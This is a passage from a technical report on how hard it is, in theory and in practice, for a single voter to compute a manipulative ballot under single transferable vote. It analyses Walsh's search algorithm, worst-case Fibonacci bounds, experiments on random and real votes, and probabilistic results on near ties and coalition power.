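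At the start, c1 is lowest with one vote. The manipulator can give c1 a second vote, which ties it with c2, and the tie-breaking rule then eliminates c2. In the next round c1 still has two votes and c3 has three, so c1 is eliminated and the manipulator's vote can go to another candidate. If the manipulator instead lets c1 be eliminated first, the same choice arises between c2 and c3. The manipulator can postpone almost any candidate's elimination by exactly one round, which is the worst case in the derivation above.

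The pattern fails only at the end, where cm has collected too many ballots for any other candidate to catch up, so the total is a little smaller than the bound. With 20 candidates the search makes 24,474 calls, about 85% of the bound of 28,655, and this percentage stays nearly the same as m increases. A better analysis of this algorithm therefore could not lower the growth base of 1.618.

The search doesn't help the manipulator, because cm wins in every branch when there are three or more candidates. The manipulator's vote can change only the order in which the losers drop out.

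The example is also hard only for a search that doesn't store its results. A state depends only on which candidates remain and where the manipulator's vote is, and in these elections the same states recur many times. With 20 candidates there are only 38 different states, so a program that stored the answer for each one and reused it would finish almost at once. Storing answers cannot make every election easy unless P equals NP, because the improved search would run in polynomial time if the number of different states were always polynomial in m and n.

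### Walsh's two changes

The original algorithm finds every candidate the manipulator could elect. A manipulator who only wants to know whether one particular candidate can win doesn't need all of that information. Walsh (2009), in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, described two changes for this case:

1. Abandon a branch as soon as the chosen candidate drops out.
2. Stop the whole search as soon as the chosen candidate wins in some branch.

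The new version returns "yes" or "no" instead of a set of winners. It skips a call if the candidate about to drop out is the chosen one. At a near tie, it first tries the branch in which the manipulator lets the lowest candidate drop out. It tries the other branch only if the first one fails. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) lists this last point as a third improvement, though it follows from the second change.

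In the ten-voter election, the modified search takes four calls instead of five when the chosen candidate is p, because it stops the first branch at call 2, where p is about to drop out, and skips call 3. It takes three calls to confirm that a can win and two to show that b cannot. Checking all three candidates separately therefore takes nine calls, while the original algorithm checks all three in five. The modified version is better for a manipulator with one target, but a voter who wants the best available result may have to run it up to m times.

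How much the changes help depends on the target. In the 20-candidate election described above, the original algorithm always makes 24,474 calls. The modified one behaves very differently for different candidates:

| Chosen candidate | Calls | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 2 | no | c1 drops out in the first or second round of every branch |
| c20 | 20 | yes | the first branch succeeds |
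| c19 | 15,125 | no | c19 survives until near the end of every branch and never wins |

In the last row, where the target is c19, the search never succeeds, so it cannot stop early, and it can abandon each branch only near the end. The two changes save about 38% of the calls in this case, but they do not reduce the growth rate. When the target is the second-highest-numbered candidate, each added candidate still multiplies the number of calls by about 1.618. Fib(m+3) − 2 is still an upper bound for the modified algorithm, because both changes only remove calls.

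Other descriptions of the algorithm can make it look much slower than this. SVVAMP, a software package for studying how often voting rules can be manipulated, has an exact option for a single voter under STV. Its documentation says the option is adapted from Walsh's 2010 algorithm, labels it non-polynomial and gives its complexity as m!. For the algorithm Walsh published, m! is a correct upper bound for three or more candidates, but with 20 candidates it is too high by a factor of almost 10^14.

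Published counts of search nodes also differ slightly from counts of calls. With two candidates, the original algorithm must make at least two calls, but Walsh reports an average of 1.46 nodes, so those figures must leave out some of the calls. The difference is too small to affect a comparison with the bound for many candidates.

Both versions of the search split only at near ties. Without near ties, the original algorithm makes exactly m calls, one for each round and one for the winner. With a single near tie in the search, it makes fewer than 2m calls, or at most 39 for 20 candidates. Conitzer and colleagues expected most searches to be this short. They wrote that in a large election where the manipulator's vote carries little weight, the manipulator is unlikely to be able to save a candidate "even more than once".

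## Measured search effort on random and real votes

Walsh counted how often the search splits by running it on many STV elections with a single manipulator. He reported the results in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, then extended the work in a 2010 conference paper and a 2011 journal article. All three papers give the same growth rates. The two later ones also compare Conitzer and colleagues' original algorithm with the modified one.

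### The test elections

Each test election has m candidates, one manipulator and n other voters. A program generates the n ballots and picks one candidate at random as the target. It then runs the modified search until it finds a ballot that elects the target or proves that none exists. Walsh generated 1,000 elections for each combination of m and n, typically using every power of two from 1 to 128 for both, and reported the mean number of search nodes.

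The simplest source of ballots is impartial culture, in which voters are independent and all m! rankings are equally likely. Real voters don't behave like this. Researchers still use the model because, according to *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, many regard it as a worst case for various properties of voting rules.

The search can return "yes" even when the manipulator doesn't change the result, since the target might have won anyway. With 128 candidates, a random target wins without manipulation in about one in 128 elections. Walsh found a significant chance of changing the result only when there were few voters and few candidates. In the large elections, most searches therefore end in "no", and the measured effort goes mainly into proving that the manipulator cannot elect the target.

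Choosing the target at random probably also lowers the averages, because the modified search is short when the target has no real chance of winning. A real manipulator would usually pick a candidate with some chance.

### Equal numbers of candidates and voters

The most detailed published results are for elections with as many voters as candidates. The last column below gives the largest possible number of branches, Fib(m+1), which comes from the analysis in the previous section, not from Walsh's results.

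| m = n | Original, nodes | Original, seconds | Modified, nodes | Modified, seconds | Most branches possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.00 | 1.24 | 0.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.28 | 0.00 | 1.59 | 0.00 | 5 |
| 8 | 11.80 | 0.00 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 34 |
| 16 | 59.05 | 0.03 | 12.62 | 0.01 | 1,597 |
| 32 | 570.11 | 0.63 | 55.20 | 0.09 | 3,524,578 |
| 64 | 14,676.17 | 33.22 | 963.39 | 3.00 | 1.7 × 10^13 |
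| 128 | 8,429,800.00 | 6,538.13 | 159,221.10 | 176.68 | 4.1 × 10^26 |

With 128 candidates, the original algorithm took nearly two hours on average and the modified one about three minutes. At that size, 1.62^m is more than 10^26, so the bound is more than 10^19 times the number of nodes that even the original algorithm examined. The gap is much smaller in small elections. With 8 candidates, the original algorithm used about 12 of a possible 34 branches, and with 4 candidates it used about two-thirds of the maximum.

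The times come from a Lisp program running on a desktop computer with a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 processor. Current hardware would shorten them considerably but wouldn't change the node counts.

Walsh doesn't define a node, but a node in the table seems to be a whole branch of the search, from a split to the end of the count. A search that never splits would then count as one node, however many rounds it simulates. The smallest cases support this reading. With two candidates and two voters, the voters agree half the time, and the search then has one branch because the manipulator's vote changes nothing. When they disagree, the manipulator decides the election and the search has two branches, so the mean is 1.5. The same calculation for four candidates and four voters gives 3.34. These means are close to the measured 1.46 and 3.28, whereas counting calls would give at least 2 and 4.

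The modified algorithm's advantage depends on the voter having a fixed target. At m = n = 128, it used one fifty-third as many nodes as the original, but each node took longer, so it ran in about one thirty-seventh of the time. One run of the original covers every target. Running the modified algorithm separately for all 128 candidates would take about 128 × 159,221, or 20.4 million, nodes, more than twice the original's 8.4 million. The original also needs fewer nodes to check every candidate at all the other sizes in the table.

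Walsh gives no sample size for the table; the figure of 1,000 elections per point applies only to the experiments that follow it. A thousand runs of the original algorithm at the largest size would have taken about 76 days on one machine. The published numbers are all means, which don't show whether a few elections were very hard. Walsh reports that the median and other percentiles behaved similarly but doesn't print them. Walsh does say in the first paper that, across millions of elections, none took more than a few minutes and most took a few seconds.

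### The growth rate with a fixed number of voters

Walsh also held the number of voters fixed and increased only the number of candidates, m. The search effort appeared to grow exponentially. A curve of the form c·d^m fitted the data with d = 1.008 and an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. According to this fit, each added candidate makes the search 0.8% longer, compared with 62% under the worst-case bound.

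A growth factor of 1.008 per candidate can't be the general rate, because it would multiply the effort by only about 2.8 over 128 candidates, and the rise in the table is far steeper. The next table converts that rise into an average growth factor for each added candidate.

| Increase in m and n | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| 16 to 32 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 32 to 64 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
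| 64 to 128 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

Part of the difference comes from the design of the two experiments. In the table, the number of voters rises with the number of candidates, and when there are many candidates, extra voters make the search longer. The fit leaves this effect out. Walsh plotted six curves, for 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 voters, but gave a single value of d without saying which curve or curves it describes.

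Growth by a factor of 1.008 per candidate can't describe the whole curve for 128 voters. The mean is 159,221 nodes with 128 candidates, but the search can make at most three calls with two candidates. The effort therefore grows by a factor of at least 53,000 over the 126 added candidates, an average factor of at least 1.09 per candidate. If it grew by a factor of 1.008 per candidate and ended at 159,221, it would have to start at about 58,000 nodes with two candidates. For 64 voters, the same calculation from 2 to 64 candidates gives an average factor of about 1.10. A base of 1.008 is more plausible for elections with very few voters.

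Extrapolated search times depend heavily on the growth rate used. With a growth base of 1.008, the modified algorithm's average search with 256 candidates would take about eight minutes on the same machine. At the rate between the last two rows of the table, with 256 voters as well, it would visit about 4 billion nodes and take about eight weeks. The second estimate is probably too high, since the growth factor was still falling at 128, but the first has no support for an electorate of this size.

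For elections with about as many voters as candidates, the best estimate from these data is that search effort near the top of the tested range grows by a factor of 1.08 per candidate with the modified algorithm and 1.10 with the original. Both factors are far below 1.62, but neither is an asymptotic growth rate, because the factor changes from row to row.

Walsh conjectured in the first paper that it is easy to compute whether a single voter can manipulate any STV election with a hundred or fewer voters and candidates. Sampling cannot show that this holds for every election of that size. The journal article lists elections with "hundreds of candidates" among the cases where manipulation was hard to compute, although the largest STV elections it describes have 128 candidates.

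The number of voters has a different effect from the number of candidates. When Walsh fixed the number of candidates and varied the number of voters, the search stayed easy unless both were large. A voter in a large electorate with few candidates has little to compute and little chance of changing the result.

### Correlated votes

Under impartial culture, voters agree only by chance. To make agreement more likely, Walsh used the Pólya–Eggenberger urn model. The urn starts with one copy of each of the *m*! rankings. Each voter in turn draws a ranking at random, then returns it to the urn with *a* extra copies. Setting *a* = 0 gives impartial culture, and *a* = 1 gives impartial anonymous culture, in which every possible tally of how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely.

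m! grows so fast that a fixed number of extra copies would have almost no effect when there are many candidates, so Walsh set a equal to m!. The first draw then doubles the size of the urn. With three candidates, the urn starts with six rankings and has twelve after the first draw. Seven of these are copies of the first voter's ranking, so the second voter agrees with the first with probability 7/12. This probability approaches one half as m increases.

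This is a very strong correlation. The second voter draws one of the original rankings, rather than an added copy, with probability 1/2, the third with 1/3, and the 64th with 1/64. The probabilities for all 64 voters sum to less than five, so on average they cast fewer than five different rankings, however many candidates there are.

On these elections the fit gave a growth base of 1.001 with an R² of 0.99. Which curve Walsh fitted matters less here, because the curves for different numbers of voters nearly coincide. A base of 1.001 raises the effort by only 14% over 128 candidates. An exponential that slow is almost a straight line over this range, so the good fit doesn't show that the growth is exponential.

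Walsh got almost the same results with two other kinds of correlated votes, single-peaked and single-troughed, so neither kind of correlation made the search hard. Single-peaked votes follow the left-to-right pattern described in the first section. In single-troughed votes, each voter likes candidates more the further they are from a least favourite, as residents might when ranking sites for an incinerator.

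### Votes from NASA scientists and a hiring committee

Both random models can produce any ranking, but real voters may never cast some rankings. Walsh therefore also sampled from two sets of real votes.

The larger set came from NASA. Ten teams of scientists had ranked 32 possible trajectories for a Mariner spacecraft by scientific value. The other came from a faculty hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine, and consisted of ten votes on three candidates. To get elections of different sizes from the NASA data, Walsh used the following procedure:

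- For up to 10 voters, take a random subset of the ten rankings. For more, draw repeatedly from the same ten.
- For up to 32 candidates, take a random subset of the trajectories. For more, add copies of existing ones.
- Give each copy the same rank as its original, then have each voter break these ties at random, independently of the others.

Walsh applied the same procedure to the hiring data. For both data sets, the search effort again seemed to grow exponentially with m, but much more slowly than 1.62^m, and the search easily handled 128 candidates. Walsh does not give the base of the exponential for either data set.

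These samples are weak evidence about real elections. An election with 128 voters repeats each team's ranking about 13 times, and one with 128 candidates contains four copies of each trajectory. Random tie-breaking determines the order among the copies, so much of the variety in the largest elections is random. The hiring data are even more limited, because they include only three candidates, who can be ranked in only six ways. An election with 48 candidates therefore has 16 copies of each person.

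Walsh defends the copies, or clones, by arguing that similar candidates occur in real elections, sometimes by design. The economist Nicolaus Tideman, for example, recalled becoming class treasurer at 12 by nominating his main rival's best friend, which split the rival's vote. Such cases are a reason to study elections with some clones, but they don't show that an election with 16-fold clones resembles an ordinary one.

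### Looking for a threshold

Hard elections could be concentrated in some region even when the average search effort is low. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, describes how researchers look for such a region, using a method developed for satisfiability and other NP-hard problems.

A random 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which restricts three variables. If there are few clauses per variable, the formula usually has many solutions and a search soon finds one. If there are many clauses per variable, contradictions appear early and the search can rule out most branches quickly. In between, at about 4.3 clauses per variable, the probability that a random formula has a solution falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the fall is steeper for larger formulas. Computer scientists call this a phase transition. The hardest formulas tend to be near it,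 because they have few solutions but many partial assignments that don't lead to a contradiction until late in the search.

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, argued that this pattern holds for NP-complete problems in general, which have at least one parameter with a critical value where the hard cases lie. Gent and Walsh, in *The SAT Phase Transition*, confirmed the easy-hard-easy pattern for several classes of random formulas. They also found that difficulty varied much more when the clauses in a formula had different lengths.

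Walsh found that STV manipulation didn't follow the same pattern. The probability that the manipulator can elect the target declined gradually with more voters or candidates, and the curve didn't approach a step as the elections grew. The longest searches came when m and n were both large, where the manipulator almost never succeeds, and not in the middle of the decline.

Walsh suggested that the smooth curve might be a sign that manipulations are easy to find, since similar curves occur in polynomial-time problems such as colouring a graph with two colours. *Determining computational complexity from characteristic 'phase transitions'* (1999) gave this some theoretical support by linking continuous transitions to polynomial growth in typical effort, and discontinuous ones to exponential growth. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012), Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz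 proved that the corresponding curve for coalitions is smooth under most common rules, including STV, when voters are independent.

A smooth curve does not reliably show that a problem is easy, though. Random systems of parity equations have a sharp threshold between solvable and unsolvable, yet elimination of variables solves them in polynomial time. There is also a simpler reason to expect a smooth curve here, which is that when voters choose at random between two candidates, the probability that one ballot can decide the vote falls roughly as 1/√n, however hard it is to find the right ballot. The node counts are better evidence that the problem is easy than the shape of the curve is.

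### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated these measurements for STV with independent code or on a large collection of real ballots. Later papers cite the original measurements instead. For example, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) uses the 2010 paper as its evidence that STV is easy to manipulate in practice. SVVAMP includes an adaptation of the algorithm, but its documentation gives no node counts.

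The closest follow-up, *Ties Matter* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013), studied a single manipulator under a different rule, Borda. It used nearly the same range of election sizes and again 1,000 elections per point. It resolved ties by picking a random ballot and electing whichever tied candidate that ballot ranks highest, which makes the manipulator's problem NP-hard. A brute-force program, limited to one hour per election, failed to find the best ballot in only 7 of 420,000 elections. This is a second NP-hard problem for a single voter that was nearly always easy on random votes, although more than 95% of the elections had no tie to resolve.

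PrefLib, an online library of real rankings from many sources, now provides better data than the NASA rankings. *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) used it for a related NP-hard problem, finding every candidate who could win an STV election under some way of breaking ties. In 9.2% of the PrefLib profiles, more than one candidate could win. Exact ties that affect the winner are therefore not rare in that collection, so it would be a harder test for the single-voter search than two sets of ten votes.

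For large public elections, solvers that compute the margin often make it unnecessary to search for a manipulation. The margin is the smallest number of ballots that someone would have to alter to change the result, so if it is two or more, no single voter can change the winner. One exact algorithm for single-winner elections finds the margin of the 2013 Minneapolis mayoral election, which had 36 candidates, in under five seconds, while an earlier algorithm was still running after 72 hours. The newer algorithm takes less than 0.04 seconds for each of the 93 contests in the 2015 election for the lower house of New South Wales. Research on margins continues because they help officials audit results. *Advances in STV Margin Computation* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2026) improves the lower bounds for the harder case of STV with several seats.

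The low counts for STV don't necessarily hold for other rules that eliminate candidates in rounds. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* reports experiments in which both rules were often difficult to manipulate.

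## Why random votes produce small search trees

Walsh measured the search effort but did not derive it, and no later paper appears to have explained why it is so low. The explanation below follows from the algorithm. Its numbers are estimates made for this report, except where a source is named.

The search splits only at near ties and cannot split again while the manipulator's vote is locked, so the size of the tree depends on how often near ties occur and how long locks last.

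A simple model shows how much each of these matters. Suppose that every free round has a near tie with probability q, and that every lock lasts for L eliminations. With m candidates standing, the average number of branches B then satisfies

B(m) = B(m−1) + q·B(m−1−L)

The first term is the branch in which the lowest candidate drops out. The second is the branch in which the manipulator saves that candidate, someone else drops out, and the vote becomes free again L eliminations later. If each added candidate multiplies B by d, then

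d^L·(d − 1) = q

When q = 1 and L = 1, the equation becomes d² = d + 1, whose positive root is the golden ratio, and this gives the worst-case bound. The growth base is smaller when near ties are rarer or locks are longer.

| Chance of a near tie in a free round, q | Growth base if a lock lasts 1 elimination | Growth base if a lock lasts 10 eliminations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.14 |
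| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

For the original algorithm, the measured growth factor between 64 and 128 candidates was about 1.10. The model gives this value if one free round in nine has a near tie and locks are as short as possible, or if every free round has a near tie and locks last about 24 eliminations. In a real count, q and L change from round to round and depend heavily on the number of voters per candidate.

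### Many voters and few candidates

Under impartial culture, for any set of r candidates who might remain at some stage, each of the n ballots is equally likely to count for any of them, so each candidate has about n/r votes. The difference between two candidates' totals has variance 2n/r, as if each total varied independently with a standard deviation of √(n/r). With 10 candidates remaining and 10,000 voters, the average total is 1,000 and this standard deviation is about 32.

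In a near tie, the two lowest totals are almost equal. If they are exactly equal, one more vote always changes who drops out. If they differ by one, the extra vote creates a tie, and the manipulator's candidate then survives about half the time under a fixed tie-breaking order. Together, these cases are roughly equivalent to a gap of less than one vote on a continuous scale.

For r independent standard normal variables, the probability density of a zero gap between the two lowest is

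r(r−1) ∫ φ(x)² (1 − Φ(x))^(r−2) dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. Integration by parts turns this into E(r), the expected value of the largest of r standard normal variables. The chance of a near tie in a round with r candidates is therefore about

E(r)·√(r/n)

For r = 10, E(r) is 1.54, so with 10,000 voters the chance is 4.9%. Since E(r) is always below √(2 ln r), the simpler expression √(2r ln r / n) is an upper limit for this estimate. It gives 6.8% in the same case.

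Adding up these chances for every round, from m candidates down to two, gives an estimate of the number of near ties in a whole count.

| Candidates | Chance of a near tie in the first round, 10,000 voters | Near ties in the whole count, 10,000 voters | Near ties in the whole count, 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 8% | 0.96 | 0.10 |

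The last two columns are somewhat too low because they treat each round as a fresh draw, whereas most ballots stay where they were in the previous round. Once the lowest candidate has gone, the next few tend to be closer together than a fresh draw would put them. Near ties still become rarer at the same rate as n grows. One can prove this by adding up the chances of a near tie over all the sets of candidates that could remain, whether or not the count reaches them. There are fewer than 2^m such sets, so for fixed m the total still falls as 1/√n, though with a much larger constant.

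The search never splits and makes exactly m calls if the other voters' ballots produce no near tie on their own, and it makes at most Fib(m+3) − 2 calls if they do. The expected number of calls is therefore at most m plus a multiple of 1.62^m/√n, where the multiplier depends on m. For 10 candidates, this limit is about 72 calls with 10,000 voters and 16 with a million, based on the table's rough chances of a near tie.

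Even these figures are pessimistic, because they are based on the assumption that a single near tie leads to the largest possible tree. A search with only one near tie makes fewer than 2m calls. For any fixed number of candidates, the exponential term approaches zero as the number of voters grows, and the average search becomes barely longer than an ordinary count.

*How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) proves a result that supports this rate. It counts an STV election as tied if different ways of breaking ties during the count can produce different winners. For a fixed number of candidates, the chance of a tie between two possible winners under impartial culture is of order 1/√n. This is hard to prove because the usual central limit theorems have an error of about 1/√n, as large as the probability itself. Simulations with four candidates, 20 to 200 voters and 100,000 elections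 per setting agreed with the 1/√n rate.

*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) shows that under STV, the chance that some single voter could change the winner by voting differently is also of order 1/√n. The chance that some voter could change the winner to a candidate they prefer is of the same order. Earlier work had shown only that this latter chance was at most of order 1/√n and at least of order 1/n^67. A single ballot can change the winner only if some round is extremely close, so the chance of a near tie cannot shrink much faster than 1/√n.

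Both results hold the number of candidates, m, fixed, and Xia warns that the constants may be exponentially large in m, so we can conclude little from them about an election with 128 candidates and 128 voters. They also count only ties or changes that affect the winner. The search also splits at near ties between candidates who have no chance of winning, so it can branch many times in an election that no single voter can influence.

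Near ties are much rarer if some candidates are reliably more popular than others. If the two weakest of them have expected shares of 5% and 7% among 10,000 voters, the expected gap is 200 votes, nearly six standard deviations, so a near tie between them almost never happens. If every round has a gap like this, the chance of any near tie falls exponentially with n. Xia also studied models in which different voters have different probabilities of casting each ranking. In these models, the chance of an STV tie is zero, exponentially small, or of polynomial order like 1/√n, depending on the probabilities. Under impartial culture, in which all candidates are equally popular, the chance falls at the slower polynomial rate.

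Even so, Xia found STV ties in 7.5% of 307 PrefLib profiles, close to the 9.2% mentioned earlier.

In the first of the STV papers, Walsh gave a shorter argument that hard cases are unlikely in practice. Voters can hardly be expected to rank more than about a hundred candidates, and a single voter usually cannot manipulate an election with more than a hundred voters. The second point is not quite enough, because showing that no manipulation exists might take a long search. When near ties are rare, though, the search is short whether or not a manipulation exists.

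### Few voters and many candidates

In the opposite case, with far more candidates than voters, almost every early round has near ties. The search still stays small because locks last a long time.

With n voters, at most n candidates have any first-place votes. If there are 4 voters and 128 candidates, at least 124 candidates start with none. They all drop out before any candidate with a first-place vote does, unless the manipulator saves one of them. Eliminating them moves no ballots, because nobody ranked them first.

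Suppose the manipulator saves a candidate x from this group. Candidate x then has one vote, and the rest of the group have none. The manipulator's vote stays with x until every other candidate without a first-place vote has been eliminated, which can take more than 100 rounds. The search cannot branch during those rounds.

The early rounds therefore give the manipulator only one real decision: which of the candidates without first places to save, if any. With z such candidates there are at most z + 1 possibilities. After that, no more than n + 1 candidates are left, and the usual Fibonacci bound limits what can follow. The whole search has at most

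(z + 1)·Fib(n+1)

branches. For 4 voters and 128 candidates the limit is 625, compared with a worst case of 4.1 × 10^26 for elections with 128 candidates and any number of voters.

For a fixed number of voters, this limit grows in proportion to the number of candidates, m. The number of calls can grow faster, roughly as m², because the search may have to eliminate most of the group one by one in each branch. Both growth rates are polynomial in m.

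This may explain why Walsh could fit the data for a fixed number of voters with a growth base as low as 1.008. A quantity proportional to m does not grow exponentially, but near m = 128 each added candidate increases it by 1/128, or about 0.8%. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the fit also covers smaller elections. The explanation also works only for curves with few voters, because with 128 voters the limit involves Fib(129), about 4 × 10^26, and is too large to be useful.

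Walsh's modified algorithm should do even better here. When candidates far outnumber voters, a randomly chosen target usually has no first-place votes. It can survive the early rounds only if the manipulator saves it, so the algorithm can abandon every branch where the manipulator saves another candidate with no first-place votes.

The same reasoning applies to the urn model, but with the number of different rankings in place of the number of voters. In Walsh's version, 4 voters cast at most about 2.1 different rankings on average, and 64 voters cast at most about 4.7.

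If 64 voters cast only five different rankings, at most five candidates are ranked first on any ballot. With 128 candidates, the search then has at most 124 × 8, or 992, branches. Ballots with the same ranking move together from one candidate to the next, so each later total is the sum of a few blocks of votes. When the blocks differ in size, two totals are seldom within one vote of each other. Multiplying the electorate by 16 adds fewer than three different rankings on average, so it makes sense that the curves for different numbers of voters nearly coincided in Walsh's urn experiments.

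### About as many voters as candidates

Neither argument shows that the tree stays small when m and n are both large and similar in size. With 128 candidates and 128 voters under impartial culture, on average about 47 candidates have no first places and another 47 have exactly one. The first 47 or so rounds work as in the previous case, with long locks and a near tie almost every time. But about 80 candidates then remain, instead of the four or five in that case, and their totals are small whole numbers with many ties.

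From then on, each elimination also moves ballots. Saving one candidate instead of another can change the totals in later rounds, so the branches no longer lead to nearly the same position. Locks also become shorter, because fewer candidates share the lowest total and removing them takes fewer eliminations. The combination of frequent near ties and shorter locks produces large trees, and the measured averages were highest here.

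The number of locks on any one branch is still limited, because each completed lock raises the lowest total by at least one. Suppose the lowest candidate, x, has s votes from the other voters, and the manipulator saves x. Candidate x now has s + 1 votes and can drop out only when no candidate has fewer. A candidate's total never falls while they remain in the race, so when x drops out and frees the manipulator's vote, every remaining candidate has at least s + 1 votes.

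This limits the number of completed locks, J, as follows:

1. After half of the locks, every remaining candidate has at least J/2 votes.
2. Each of the other J/2 locks removes at least two candidates: the one who drops out when the lock starts and the one the manipulator saved. So at least J candidates must remain.
3. These candidates have at least J × J/2 votes between them, which cannot exceed n. Therefore J is at most about √(2n).

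With 128 voters, a branch can have at most 16 completed locks, whereas 128 candidates alone would allow nearly 64. A branch is fully determined by the rounds in which its locks begin, so there are fewer than 10^21 branches. This bound is several hundred thousand times smaller than the Fibonacci limit, but still far larger than the original algorithm's average of 8.4 million nodes. Most of the difference must come from how long locks actually last and how often there is no near tie to start one.

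The limit on locks also helps explain why more voters can make the search longer. When there are many candidates and few voters, the lowest total can rise only a little, so the manipulator can save only a few candidates one after another. Adding voters allows more locks, but with enough voters, near ties become rare and the search effort must fall again.

In Walsh's experiments with many candidates, the search effort rose with the number of voters up to 128, the largest electorate tested. No published source appears to show where it peaks. The decline after the peak may continue up to very large electorates. For 128 candidates, the estimate from the case with many voters puts the expected number of near ties in the whole count below one only at about five million voters. The actual threshold is probably higher, since that estimate is too low. The average tree could start shrinking at far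 fewer voters.

The closest evidence comes from the related problem of finding every possible STV winner when ties can be broken in any way. In *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking*, Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) fixed the number of candidates at 20, varied the number of voters, and found that running time was highest when there were also 20 voters. Their search also branches when candidates are tied for last place, so it should respond to the number of voters in a similar way. But it branches only at exact ties, can eliminate any of the tied candidates, and has no manipulator whose vote becomes locked. The search effort for manipulation could therefore peak at a different ratio of voters to candidates.

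### Near ties that change the winner

The elections in the hardness proofs have a near tie for every choice, and each lock ends just before the next one, so they avoid both effects that keep random trees small. Random votes rarely produce such a sequence in a large electorate. With n voters and a fixed number of candidates m, the chance of s separate near ties in one count falls roughly as 1/n^(s/2). With a million voters, each additional near tie makes the event about a thousand times less likely, apart from constants that depend on m. Xia's results show the same pattern for larger ties, where the chance that k candidates could each win is of order 1/n^((k−1)/2).

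Even when near ties occur, most probably do not affect the winner. In *The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote*, Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues (2025) calculated how often a single voter can profit from changing each round, using impartial anonymous culture and very large electorates. In that limit, the set of manipulable elections becomes a geometric region whose volume a computer can calculate exactly, so they did not need random samples.

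With four candidates, manipulations in the round with three candidates left had a total volume of 0.120, relative to the volume of all elections in which the two relevant candidates tie. First-round manipulations had a total volume of 0.0491, so about 71% of the opportunities came when three candidates remained. Opportunities that involved more than one round were rarer by a factor proportional to the number of voters.

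The typical manipulation in their results helps a weak candidate reach the final two, where that candidate loses to someone the manipulator prefers. The eleventh voter in the running example does this by ranking b first.

Near ties, by contrast, are more common in early rounds, when more candidates remain. According to the estimate E(r)·√(r/n), they are about 40% more common with four candidates left than with three, and nearly six times as common with 20 left. The two calculations use different vote models, though Carrasco and colleagues expect the models to give qualitatively similar results. Together, the calculations suggest that the search splits mostly in early rounds, among weak candidates, where the manipulator's vote usually changes only the order in which losers drop out. The modified algorithm still has to follow these branches as long as the target survives.

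Carrasco and colleagues suspect the pattern continues with more candidates, so that rounds with five left would matter less than rounds with four, and so on. They could not test this for five candidates because the volume calculations were just beyond what their software could handle. They advise voters to ignore every round except the one with three candidates left, since opportunities in earlier rounds are rare and hard to foresee.

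## Theorems on how often manipulation is possible and easy to find

A single voter can rarely change the winner of a large election, because near ties are rare. A coalition can overcome larger margins, and how large it must be depends on how much the vote totals vary when votes are random.

### The √n threshold

Suppose n voters choose between two candidates by tossing fair coins. Each ballot moves the first candidate's lead up or down by one, so the lead averages zero and has a standard deviation of √n. With 10,000 voters, that is 100 votes. A coalition of k additional voters can then elect either candidate if the lead is smaller than k votes in either direction.

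| Coalition size k, with 10,000 other voters | k/√n | Chance that the coalition can elect either candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 100 | 1 | 68% |
| 200 | 2 | 95% |
| 300 | 3 | 99.7% |

When the number of other voters grows from 10,000 to a million, a coalition needs 1,000 members instead of 100 to have the same chance, but its size falls from 1% to 0.1% of their number.

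Nobody has a reason to lie when there are two candidates, so the table measures a coalition's power rather than manipulation. The arithmetic is similar with more candidates. If no candidate is more popular than another, the gap between two candidates' totals is a sum of n independent contributions, so it is usually of order √n. The coalition's k ballots can change the gap by at most a fixed multiple of k.

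Procaccia and Rosenschein proved a theorem of this kind in 2007 for positional scoring rules such as plurality and Borda, which award a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. They assumed independent votes and some conditions on the distribution. As the number of voters n grows, a coalition whose size grows more slowly than √n can almost never change the result. A coalition whose size grows faster than √n, but more slowly than n, can almost always elect any candidate it likes. They concluded that the number of manipulators is usually enough to guess whether manipulation is possible.

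In 2008 Xia and Conitzer extended the theorem to generalized scoring rules. Under such a rule, each ballot contributes a fixed list of numbers, the rule adds up the lists, and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. STV is one such rule. For every set of candidates who might remain, a ballot's list has an entry for each candidate in the set. The entry is 1 if the ballot would count for that candidate when that set remains, and 0 otherwise. The order of the totals determines who drops out in each round.

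Mossel and colleagues, whose proof that the transition is smooth came up earlier, state their assumptions precisely:

- The number of candidates m is fixed.
- The rule is anonymous, meaning that it treats all voters alike.
- Voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, which gives every ranking a probability of at least δ > 0.
- Every candidate wins with probability at least w > 0, however many voters there are.

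Impartial culture satisfies these assumptions under all the common rules. Mossel and colleagues first prove, using only the four assumptions, that large coalitions are powerful. The proof considers the smallest number of ballots that must change for p to win. Changing one ballot changes this number by at most one, so by a standard inequality it rarely differs from its average by much more than √n. Since p already wins in a random profile with probability at least w, which makes the number zero, the average can be at most of order √n. In nearly every profile, changing about √n ballots is therefore enough to elect p. Because the rule is anonymous, a coalition with enough members holding each ranking can make the necessary changes itself.

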